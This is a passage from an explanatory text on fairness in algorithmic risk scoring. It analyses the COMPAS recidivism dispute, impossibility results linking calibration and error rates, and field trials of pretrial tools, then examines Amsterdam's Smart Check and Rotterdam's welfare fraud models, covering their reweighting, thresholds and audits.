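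A person's rank also depends on the norm group, which the agency chooses from eight, such as men in jail or women on probation. Someone whose raw score is higher than those of 65% of probationers but only 35% of prisoners would score 7 when compared with probationers and 4 when compared with prisoners. The guide warns that the scores have only a relative meaning.

Grouping the ten scores into three bands loses more information. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to the investigation, found that the ten scores correctly ranked 66.4% of pairs of defendants by how soon they reoffended, compared with 63.6% for the three bands.

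The words used to describe each score are a further choice. A 5 is "medium" on the recidivism scale, but on the substance abuse scale it means a problem is "highly probable", and on the financial problems scale it means one is "unlikely". Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, a sample of the report that officials receive, shows each result as a bar under such headings but doesn't show how many people with that score went on to reoffend.

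*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 60% of defendants in Broward County, Florida, who scored 7 on COMPAS reoffended. That frequency could surprise a judge, because the label for a 7 is "medium". If Northpointe had kept the same equation but printed "six in ten people like this were arrested again", some judges would probably have set higher bail.

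Biddle argues that designing recidivism tools involves trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decisions do. For example, someone has to decide whether the tool gives a probability, a rank or a word. If it gives a word, someone has to decide where "high" begins, which means judging which kind of mistake is worse.

The choice of inputs raises similar questions. Mitchell and colleagues describe a pretrial tool that stops counting missed court dates after a certain time. Its designers chose this rule for fairness, whether or not old absences still helped predict new ones.

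### ProPublica's complaint and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who had a new arrest within two years. It counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, reoffended** | 1,369 | 505 |
| **Flagged, did not reoffend** | 805 | 349 |
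| **Not flagged, reoffended** | 532 | 461 |
| **Not flagged, did not reoffend** | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Precision** | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Among those who did, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than black ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

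Northpointe replied that the right test was precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirms that precision was roughly equal for the two groups at the cut-offs that mattered. Each score also corresponded to about the same reoffending rate regardless of race. Among defendants who scored 7, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended.

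Both sides calculated correctly, but they divided the same errors by different totals. The 805 black defendants whom the tool wrongly flagged were 45% of all black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of all black defendants it flagged. The 349 white defendants it wrongly flagged were 23% of all white defendants who did not reoffend and 41% of all white defendants it flagged.

Moving the cut-off doesn't end the dispute. When ProPublica flagged only people with high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% and 5%, but the ratio between them grew.

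According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's two-year data set mistakenly included too many reoffenders, so its reoffending rate of 45.1% should have been about 36.2%. The error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds, but it does inflate precision. If the overall error rates stay as published, correcting the base rate lowers precision from 61% to about 52%, so nearly half of the people flagged did not reoffend. The 60% figure for a score of 7 is probably too high as well.

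### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova's identity links the quantities in the dispute. If $p$ is a group's base rate, $PPV$ the precision, and $FPR$ and $FNR$ the false positive and false negative rates, then

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any tool. For example, a tool might score two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, it has a precision of 0.6, meaning two wrong flags for every three right ones, and it misses 35% of reoffenders.

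| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **Reoffenders** | 500 | 400 |
| **Reoffenders flagged** | 325 | 260 |
| **Others wrongly flagged** | 217 | 173 |
| **People who don't reoffend** | 500 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | 43% | 29% |

The group with more reoffenders has more correct flags, so at equal precision it also has more wrong ones, spread among fewer non-reoffenders. To lower that group's false positive rate to 29% without missing more reoffenders, the tool would need a precision of 69% in that group. A flag would then be stronger evidence of reoffending for its members than for anyone else. In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal precision had to produce unequal rates of false positives or false negatives.

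In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about scores instead of flags. They consider three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

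The core of the proof is short. Let $s_1$ be the average score of reoffenders and $s_0$ that of everyone else. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so $p=p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0$, which rearranges to

$$s_0=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-s_1)$$

If two groups share the same $s_0$ and $s_1$ but have different values of $p$, this equation can hold for both only when $s_1=1$ and $s_0=0$. Every reoffender then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

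Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but don't guarantee them. A tool that gives everyone the base rate as their score meets all three but doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. A more informative score could still fail, for example if one group were mostly people of average risk and the other a mix of people at very low and very high risk. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to risk estimates by human judges as well as by software.

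### Which reading should a court adopt?

Supporters of equal error rates argue that a defendant who would not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a higher chance of being flagged than a defendant of another race who also would not reoffend. Chouldechova shows that if a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in punishment between the two groups' defendants who would not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if a flag meant 30 more days in jail, black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about 6.4 days longer there on average than white defendants who would not.

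Against this, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a court should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and treat equally risky people alike. Even if it does this perfectly, false positive rates can differ between groups. Suppose a court detains everyone with a risk above 30%. In one group of 100 people, half have a 10% risk and half a 40% risk. In another group of 100, 80 have a 10% risk and 20 a 40% risk. The court will wrongly detain 30 of the 75 harmless people in the first group (40%) and 12 of the 84 in the second (14%). Everyone faces the same threshold, and equalising the rates would require a different one for each group.

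Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effect of equalising false positive rates in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime and simulated detaining the 30% of defendants it rated riskiest. A single threshold would have detained 40% of black and 18% of white defendants, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%. Separate thresholds that equalised those rates led to an estimated 7% more violent crime by released defendants. About 14% of the people detained under the separate thresholds were low risk, meaning the single threshold would have released them.

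These drawbacks depend on holding the detention rate at 30%. A county that thinks its harmless black defendants spend too much time in jail could raise the threshold for everyone, or only for black defendants, and detain fewer people overall. It would then accept some extra crime in exchange for less detention, rather than detain some defendants in place of others.

Calibration by itself is also a weak protection, as its defenders admit. Suppose 20% of black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. A malicious designer could sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and give every white defendant a risk of 20%. The scores would be calibrated, but the court would detain only black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their own income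 and credit history. Their scheme protects people by trying to make the estimates as accurate as possible, which can require using characteristics such as sex. Women tend to reoffend less than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

A third group of writers thinks the choice between error rates and calibration is the wrong question. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that reformers need ways of using algorithms that avoid the dilemma. One way is to change what a score leads to. Chouldechova mentions a federal tool that officials use to plan help for people on supervision. If a high score leads to a drug programme instead of detention, a false positive harms the defendant much less, and a higher false positive rate in one group may not be unjust to that group.

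In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) object that a risk score predicts only what happens if the court does nothing. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest without cash bail, a sum that a defendant must deposit to go free. Cash bail would cut the first defendant's chance to 10% but leave the second's at 30%. Their risk scores are identical, but cash bail makes sense, if at all, only for the first. They propose scores that account for what would happen under each possible decision, including cases where bail would make things worse. The paper sets out a framework but doesn't build such a tool. Like the liver score, the tool would depend on outcomes that nobody observes. Its users would also have to say openly how bad each outcome is, which seems an advantage.

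Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) argue in *What Is Fairness?* that fairness means treating equals equally, and that a society has to decide which people count as equals. Ethnicity might affect reoffending through schooling or the place where someone grew up. A society could take responsibility for those effects and want its courts to disregard them. Judges would then need an estimate of the risk a defendant would have had without those effects. This aim is coherent, but the resulting scores would not match observed reoffending rates, and a judge worried about whether a defendant will reoffend in the next two years would have reason to ask for the ordinary estimate as well.

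### Arrest, crime and the individual defendant

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used arrests to measure reoffending. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and the police arrest three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The base rates for arrest are then 30% and 20%, even though both groups offend at the same rate. A 30% chance of arrest corresponds to a 40% chance of crime in the heavily policed group and a 60% chance in the other group. A single threshold on a perfectly calibrated arrest score would therefore hold the heavily policed group to a stricter standard.

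Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less prone to the problem. That is sensible, but it didn't close the gap in Broward County, where ProPublica found that the COMPAS scale for violence had false positive rates of 38% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Overall, only 20% of people with a medium or high score were arrested for a violent crime in the next two years.

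Even an accurate frequency describes a group. According to ProPublica, 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who looks up the reoffending rate for a "high risk" woman will find a lower number in the records of women than in the records of all defendants, and narrowing the group by her age or charge would change it again. None of these rates is the single correct measure of her risk. Equally accurate models may also make different predictions about her, as the Catalan rules did for many prisoners.

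Wisconsin's supreme court addressed this problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case that Biddle also examines. It let judges consider COMPAS at sentencing but required a written warning that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. The warning is correct but gives judges little guidance on what to do next. Judges without a score also reason from what similar people did in the past, usually with less data. A group's reoffending rate is a reasonable guide for a policy covering thousands of defendants, but a poor reason to tell one of them that he is dangerous.

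*Machine Bias* compares two defendants. COMPAS rated one the greater risk, but she had no new charges since her assessment, while the other went to prison for breaking into a warehouse. The comparison proves little about race, because a tool that ranks about a third of pairs wrongly will produce thousands of such contrasts, in both directions.

### What judges do with the scores

The best field evidence concerns a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses age and criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, a defendant's risk of committing a new crime and risk of missing court, and it flags a raised risk of violence. Each jurisdiction then converts the scores into a recommendation using a separate table, which it adapts to its own values and resources. With the PSA, local officials therefore make a choice that is partly built into Northpointe's labels.

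In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 in which court commissioners, who decide on bail soon after an arrest, saw the PSA in a random half of hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the commissioners moved modestly towards the PSA's recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, 45% went free without paying when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't.

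New crime followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and there was no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The county had already announced, in a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that all eligible defendants in custody would get a PSA from January 2020, four years before the final report.

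Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA may not have separated high-risk people from low-risk people very well in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that cash bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested, which supports the complaint that a risk score predicts the wrong thing. If the other 95% act the same way whatever the commissioner decides, even a perfect forecast of their behaviour can't help bail prevent crime.

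In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed interim data from the same trial. They found that decisions went against the PSA's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the decision-maker hadn't seen it and 25% when they had. Seeing the recommendation did not make decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

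The newest trial, in four Utah counties, had somewhat different results. Imai and colleagues analyse 9,855 first arrests, in which judges decided from paper files, with or without the PSA. The judges were harsher than the tool. When it recommended release without bail, they imposed cash bail in about 80% of cases if they hadn't seen the recommendation and 72% if they had. Across all cases, judges released about 18% of defendants without bail when they didn't have the PSA and 24% when they did. The published figures imply that roughly 16% of defendants without the PSA and 17% with it were arrested again within two years, a difference that could easily be chance. So the score led to somewhat more lenient decisions with no clear rise in crime, which many reformers would count as a gain. But defendants who aren't required to post bail don't always leave jail.

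Policy changes cover more people but are harder to interpret. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in June 2014. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* describes a study of more than 60,000 people by the research organisation MDRC. The study found that courts there used money bail less and released more people on a promise to return to court, with no increase in missed court dates or new crimes. Arnold Ventures funded the PSA's development, so it has an interest in the result. The county trained its judges and magistrates in new release standards at the same time, and the training may have caused much of the change.

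Kentucky's law HB 463 made risk assessment part of bail decisions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reviews Stevenson's study of what followed. Before the law, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained before trial than those in cities and suburbs. The gap shrank and then reversed, partly because rural areas responded more strongly to the same tool. In Virginia, according to the same review, judges at first changed their sentences in response to risk scores and later relied on the scores less. They also weighed things other than risk, such as a defendant's youth. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, but many judges think they deserve more lenience, so a judge who ignores a high score may still have understood it.

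Scores have had larger effects where they guided agencies instead of advising judges. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite an experiment in Virginia in which randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants under those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released before trial, and those released were less risky on average. In a Philadelphia trial, a risk tool let officials supervise people less closely without a significant rise in reoffending.

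The predicted gains have mostly not appeared in court. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research and finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* attributes this to judges' freedom to ignore the advice, but the Dane County results suggest that following it would not have been enough. The Broward County estimates of crime prevented, and of the loss from equalizing error rates, come from simulations in which a threshold decides every case and detention always works. In real courts, judges disagree with the tool in a quarter of cases or more, and the form of bail may change what one defendant in twenty does.

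## Amsterdam's welfare check: all three choices in one deployed system

Unlike a COMPAS score, which a judge can ignore, Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications go to the city's investigators. Officials began designing it in 2019, ran it on real applications in 2023 and dropped it that November. During the project, they chose a model family for its readability, reweighted the training data by nationality, and chose a threshold and a fairness test.

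Outsiders know more about Smart Check than about most such systems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are still few independent evaluations of public-sector AI in use. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, audited Smart Check with the city's help. It also worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw to investigate the project's history. The Pulitzer Center republished the resulting article as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

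### What the city wanted

Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of their investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator. But people who were paid too much have to return the excess, which can push them into debt. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city mainly wanted to prevent such debts rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible.

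Officials hoped Smart Check would lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors, and no bias against vulnerable groups. They projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year. They also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

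### A model that staff could read

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Here $s$ is the score, $x_j$ is the applicant's value on feature $j$, and $b$ is a constant. Training builds each curve $f_j$ from many small decision trees that use only that feature. Some versions add terms for pairs of features. The curves can bend, so the model can represent a risk that falls and then rises, which a logistic regression on the raw feature can't. Each curve also fits on a single graph that a caseworker can read, unlike the trees in a random forest.

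Suppose the constant is −0.4 and an applicant gets 0.5 for having three addresses on file, 0.3 for having received benefits before and −0.1 for their assets, and the other features cancel out. The total is 0.3, which corresponds to a score of 0.57. The city's threshold was 0.56, so the application goes to an investigator. If two addresses added only 0.3, the same person with one address fewer would score 0.52 and avoid investigation. A caseworker could therefore tell this applicant that the third address made the difference. A readable model also lets people raise the separate question of whether it is reasonable to investigate them for moving often.

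The 15 features included earlier benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. Officials excluded age and used fewer variables in response to criticism from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others.

### Past investigations as the target

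The training data covered about 3,400 earlier investigations, and the target was whether staff had judged each case "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that such a model would inherit historic biases, such as wrongly finding fault with one ethnic group more often than with others.

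The records also covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases were positive, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

### Who was wrongly flagged?

Lighthouse published these figures for the original model. "Dutch" means that the applicant had Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
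| **Share flagged** | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| **False discovery rate** | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| **False positive share** | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| **False positive rate** | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The false positive share is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, including those who did warrant investigation. If $p_a$ is the base rate in group $a$, then

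$$P(D=1,\,Y=0\mid A=a)=FPR_a\,(1-p_a)$$

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate therefore gives the share of the group who did not warrant investigation. That is $13.70/25.86=53\%$ for Dutch applicants and $17.68/43.88=40\%$ for the others, so the base rates are about 47% and 60%. Per 1,000 applicants in each group, the model's results were:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
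| **Rightly flagged** | 209 | 354 |
| **Wrongly flagged** | 137 | 177 |
| **Missed** | 261 | 243 |
| **Rightly cleared** | 393 | 226 |

The model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (137 of 346, or 40%) than for non-Dutch applicants (177 of 531, or 33%). But among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the model flagged a smaller share of Dutch applicants (137 of 530, or 26%) than of non-Dutch applicants (177 of 403, or 44%).

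The table also implies that the model missed 56% of the Dutch applicants who warranted investigation and 41% of the non-Dutch ones. The higher miss rate favored Dutch applicants if an investigation is a punishment, but left them less protected if it spares people from debt, as the city hoped.

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share across groups. Its officials reasoned that investigating people without cause harms them, and that this burden should fall evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions and neglected the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

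Their reasoning is humane, but the measure doesn't quite match it. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants. The total burden on each group would be the same, but in the non-Dutch group it would fall on fewer people who did not warrant investigation.

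In live use this flaw would have mattered less. If only 5% of one group and 9% of another warrant investigation, the false positive share is 95% of the false positive rate in the first group and 91% in the second, so the two measures are nearly equal. The false positive share is also easier to measure, because a city can calculate it by checking only the people it flags. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also have to know how many of the people it didn't flag did not warrant investigation.

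### Reweighting by nationality

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

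Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers. They had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the process it was meant to replace.

Officials responded by reweighting. They gave more weight to investigation-worthy cases with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. For cases that did not warrant investigation, they did the reverse. The reweighing formula from the mortgage case produces weights in the same directions. Suppose there are 500 past cases from each group:

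| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Western, investigation-worthy** | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| **Western, not investigation-worthy** | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| **Non-Western, investigation-worthy** | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| **Non-Western, not investigation-worthy** | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

In the original records, 40% of Western and 60% of non-Western cases are positive. After weighting, both rates are 50%. As with the loans, the records don't show whether the weighting corrects for prejudice in the old investigations or hides a real difference.

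Smart Check didn't use nationality as a feature, so the weights could affect scores only through other features. Suppose non-Western applicants more often have several addresses on file. Reducing the weight of their positive cases flattens the curve for addresses, which lowers the score of everyone with several addresses, whatever their nationality. Other features then account for more of the errors, and people with those features may get higher scores.

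That may be why parents did worse. Lighthouse found that the first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis hadn't included whether applicants had children.

For nationality, reweighting did what the city wanted and gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, because the first model's flags were already more often right for non-Dutch applicants. Lowering the scores of people with similar circumstances means flagging them only on stronger evidence, which makes those flags even more reliable.

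Lighthouse describes this trade-off as mathematically guaranteed. That overstates the result behind the COMPAS dispute, because designers can sometimes improve a poor model on several criteria at once.

Internal tests encouraged the city, showing that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch for "investigation-worthiness"), stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, took the results as permission to continue.

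### The pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August, while the register lists April to July.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to turn up a problem.

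The accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each one in parallel, but Lighthouse's audit found that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If the audit is right, the comparison with caseworkers uses figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

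Chance may account for part of the gap between men and women. If the pilot covered 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 18% of the men and 22% of the women, the relative difference would be 22%, but the gap of four percentage points would have a standard error of about two. A gap that large could occasionally appear even if the model's long-run error rates for men and women were equal. De Koning wanted to continue testing for perhaps another 12 months, which would have helped show whether the gap was due to chance, but more applicants would have faced needless investigations during that time.

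### What a score of 0.56 meant in use

A score of 0.56 looks like a 56% chance that an application warrants investigation. That reading is correct only for people like those in the training data. Suppose half of the training cases were positive, 7% of ordinary applications warrant investigation, and the score was calibrated on the training data. Suppose also that applicants who warrant investigation have the same mix of features in both populations, and that the same is true of those who don't. We can then correct the odds for the change in base rate:

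$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07/0.93}{0.5/0.5}\approx0.096$$

Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9%, so at the threshold the city would investigate roughly ten people without cause for each one who warranted investigation.

This changes the value judgement implied by the threshold. The cost rule from the lending example justifies investigating at a true probability of 56% if a needless investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error. It justifies investigating at 9% only if a missed error is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the city's wish to spare people. Officials would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 on the model's scale to investigate only at a true probability of 56% or higher.

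The 7% is uncertain because it is the share of people whom caseworkers flagged. Some of them had done nothing wrong, and caseworkers surely missed some people who had. The Participation Council put fraud at around 3% of applications, and with that base rate a score of 0.56 would mean about a 4% chance of fraud.

### Which failures this explains

The change in base rate explains the extra investigations well. Suppose 70 of 1,000 ordinary applicants warranted investigation. If the original model had kept its error rates for Dutch applicants, it would flag about 31 of those 70 and about 240 of the other 930. That is about 270 investigations, compared with 70 flags from caseworkers. Lighthouse also concludes that the threshold was probably too low, and considers this easy to fix.

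A low threshold lets in many weak cases, which also helps explain the disappointing hit rate. Under these assumptions, only about 11% of flags would have been right. The pilot's hit rate stayed close to the caseworkers', so the real change was probably smaller than the example suggests. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would have improved the hit rate only if the model still ranked applicants well, which the base rate does not guarantee.

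The reversal by nationality needs a different explanation. Suppose the city had equalized false positive shares at 14% on data with base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rates would then be 26% and 35%. If the base rate fell to 7% in both groups and the false positive rates stayed the same, the false positive shares would rise to 25% and 32%. The model would again be biased against non-Dutch applicants, the opposite of what happened.

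Something else must have changed. Perhaps nationality and errors were less closely related among ordinary applicants than among people the city had already chosen to investigate, so the weights corrected for a difference that was mostly absent. The mix of applicants may also have changed between the old investigations and 2023.

The apparent bias may also have come partly from the city staff who judged the model's flags. A flag counts as false only if staff decide that the application didn't warrant investigation. If they were less inclined to find fault with women and Dutch nationals, the model would seem to flag those groups wrongly more often. The pilot's errors ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' earlier ones, but that is weak evidence, and none of these explanations has been tested.

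### Could a fairer model have satisfied the critics?

City employees first presented their plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when so few committed fraud. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too afraid of another scandal.

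The council mainly objected that the model would subject everyone who asks for help to automated suspicion. It would do so even with identical error rates for every group, so better reweighting couldn't have answered the objection. The city's research site, Open Research Amsterdam, correctly credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, but leaves out that the council wanted the project stopped.

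Officials may also misjudge how benefit recipients see such systems. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which people who don't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers paid them for realistic estimates. A hypothetical right of appeal increased trust only slightly.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the project had unfixable flaws. Before the pilot, he warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also objected to judging people's future conduct from records of their past behaviour. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't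 applied.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, struggled with the decision to stop because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who opposed Smart Check only because it was biased. It applies less to the council, since Anke van der Vliet, one of its longest-serving members, readily agreed that the old process discriminated too. Because Smart Check showed no clear advantage over caseworkers in the pilot, the city had little benefit to weigh against the risk of adding a new system with its own problems.

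Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that showed enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. She worried that the many assessments and protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. The choice of the false positive share is an example, because it determined which groups the city saw as wronged. That choice belonged in a public debate at least as much as in a technical document.

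### The limits of the audit

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse calls this the first such arrangement it knows of.

The totals cover eight demographic divisions, including gender, citizenship, parenthood and three age limits, for the training, pre-pilot and pilot data. They are broken down by only one characteristic at a time, so they can't confirm or refute de Zwart's warning about combinations such as migrant women.

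The arrangement also required trusting the city, which could have supplied wrong numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of that, and its results largely agree with the city's internal reports. A bigger concern is that officials couldn't fully reproduce their own work. They failed to recreate the original division between training and test data, and their new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse considers the conclusions substantively the same, but the second decimal places in the table of error measures are unreliable.

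### Rotterdam's earlier model

Rotterdam's model was much more complicated and could not have been drawn as 15 curves. The city used it from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. According to an earlier audit by Lighthouse Reports, it combined 500 decision trees, built in sequence like CatBoost's, each with up to nine questions. Its 315 variables included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

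The city's code contained a script to test whether the model flagged certain groups too often, but staff confirmed that they hadn't used it. Rotterdam says it suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal assessments found bias that it couldn't remove. Thousands of people had gone through the selection before those assessments.

Lighthouse tested the model on copies of the training data that differed in a single respect, such as one in which everybody was a man and another in which everybody was a woman. Women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the high-risk range. When Lighthouse changed all the language-skill variables together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to score in that range as people with good Dutch. Combinations of characteristics had larger effects, and a migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single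 Dutch man's.

These experiments show what changed the scores, but they can't show how many of the high scores were mistakes, because Rotterdam withheld the investigation outcomes. There are therefore no false positive rates to compare with those Amsterdam disclosed.

Rotterdam's training data had the same mismatch as Amsterdam's. About half of the cases were positive, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The effect differed because Rotterdam used the scores only to rank people and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Inflated scores could therefore increase the number of investigations in Amsterdam, which flagged everyone who scored above 0.56, but not in Rotterdam.

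Ranking didn't compensate for the other gaps in Rotterdam's data. People under 27 made up nearly 7% of recipients, so a representative training set of the same size would have included about 880 of them, but Rotterdam's included only 52. Age was still by far the most important variable in the model, and young people got higher scores. Some of the model's strongest predictions were therefore about a group with very few training examples.

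It also wasn't very accurate. In its own evaluation, Rotterdam found it 50% better than random selection, which would mean about 32 hits in 100 investigations if random selection finds 21. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evidence for Lighthouse, called its performance "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but a modest gain is a weak reason to use 315 variables about people's lives.

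The Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) had already criticised the system in 2021. Its report *gekleurde technologie* found that nobody was clearly responsible for the algorithm, that outsiders couldn't trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and that low literacy could act as a proxy for origin.

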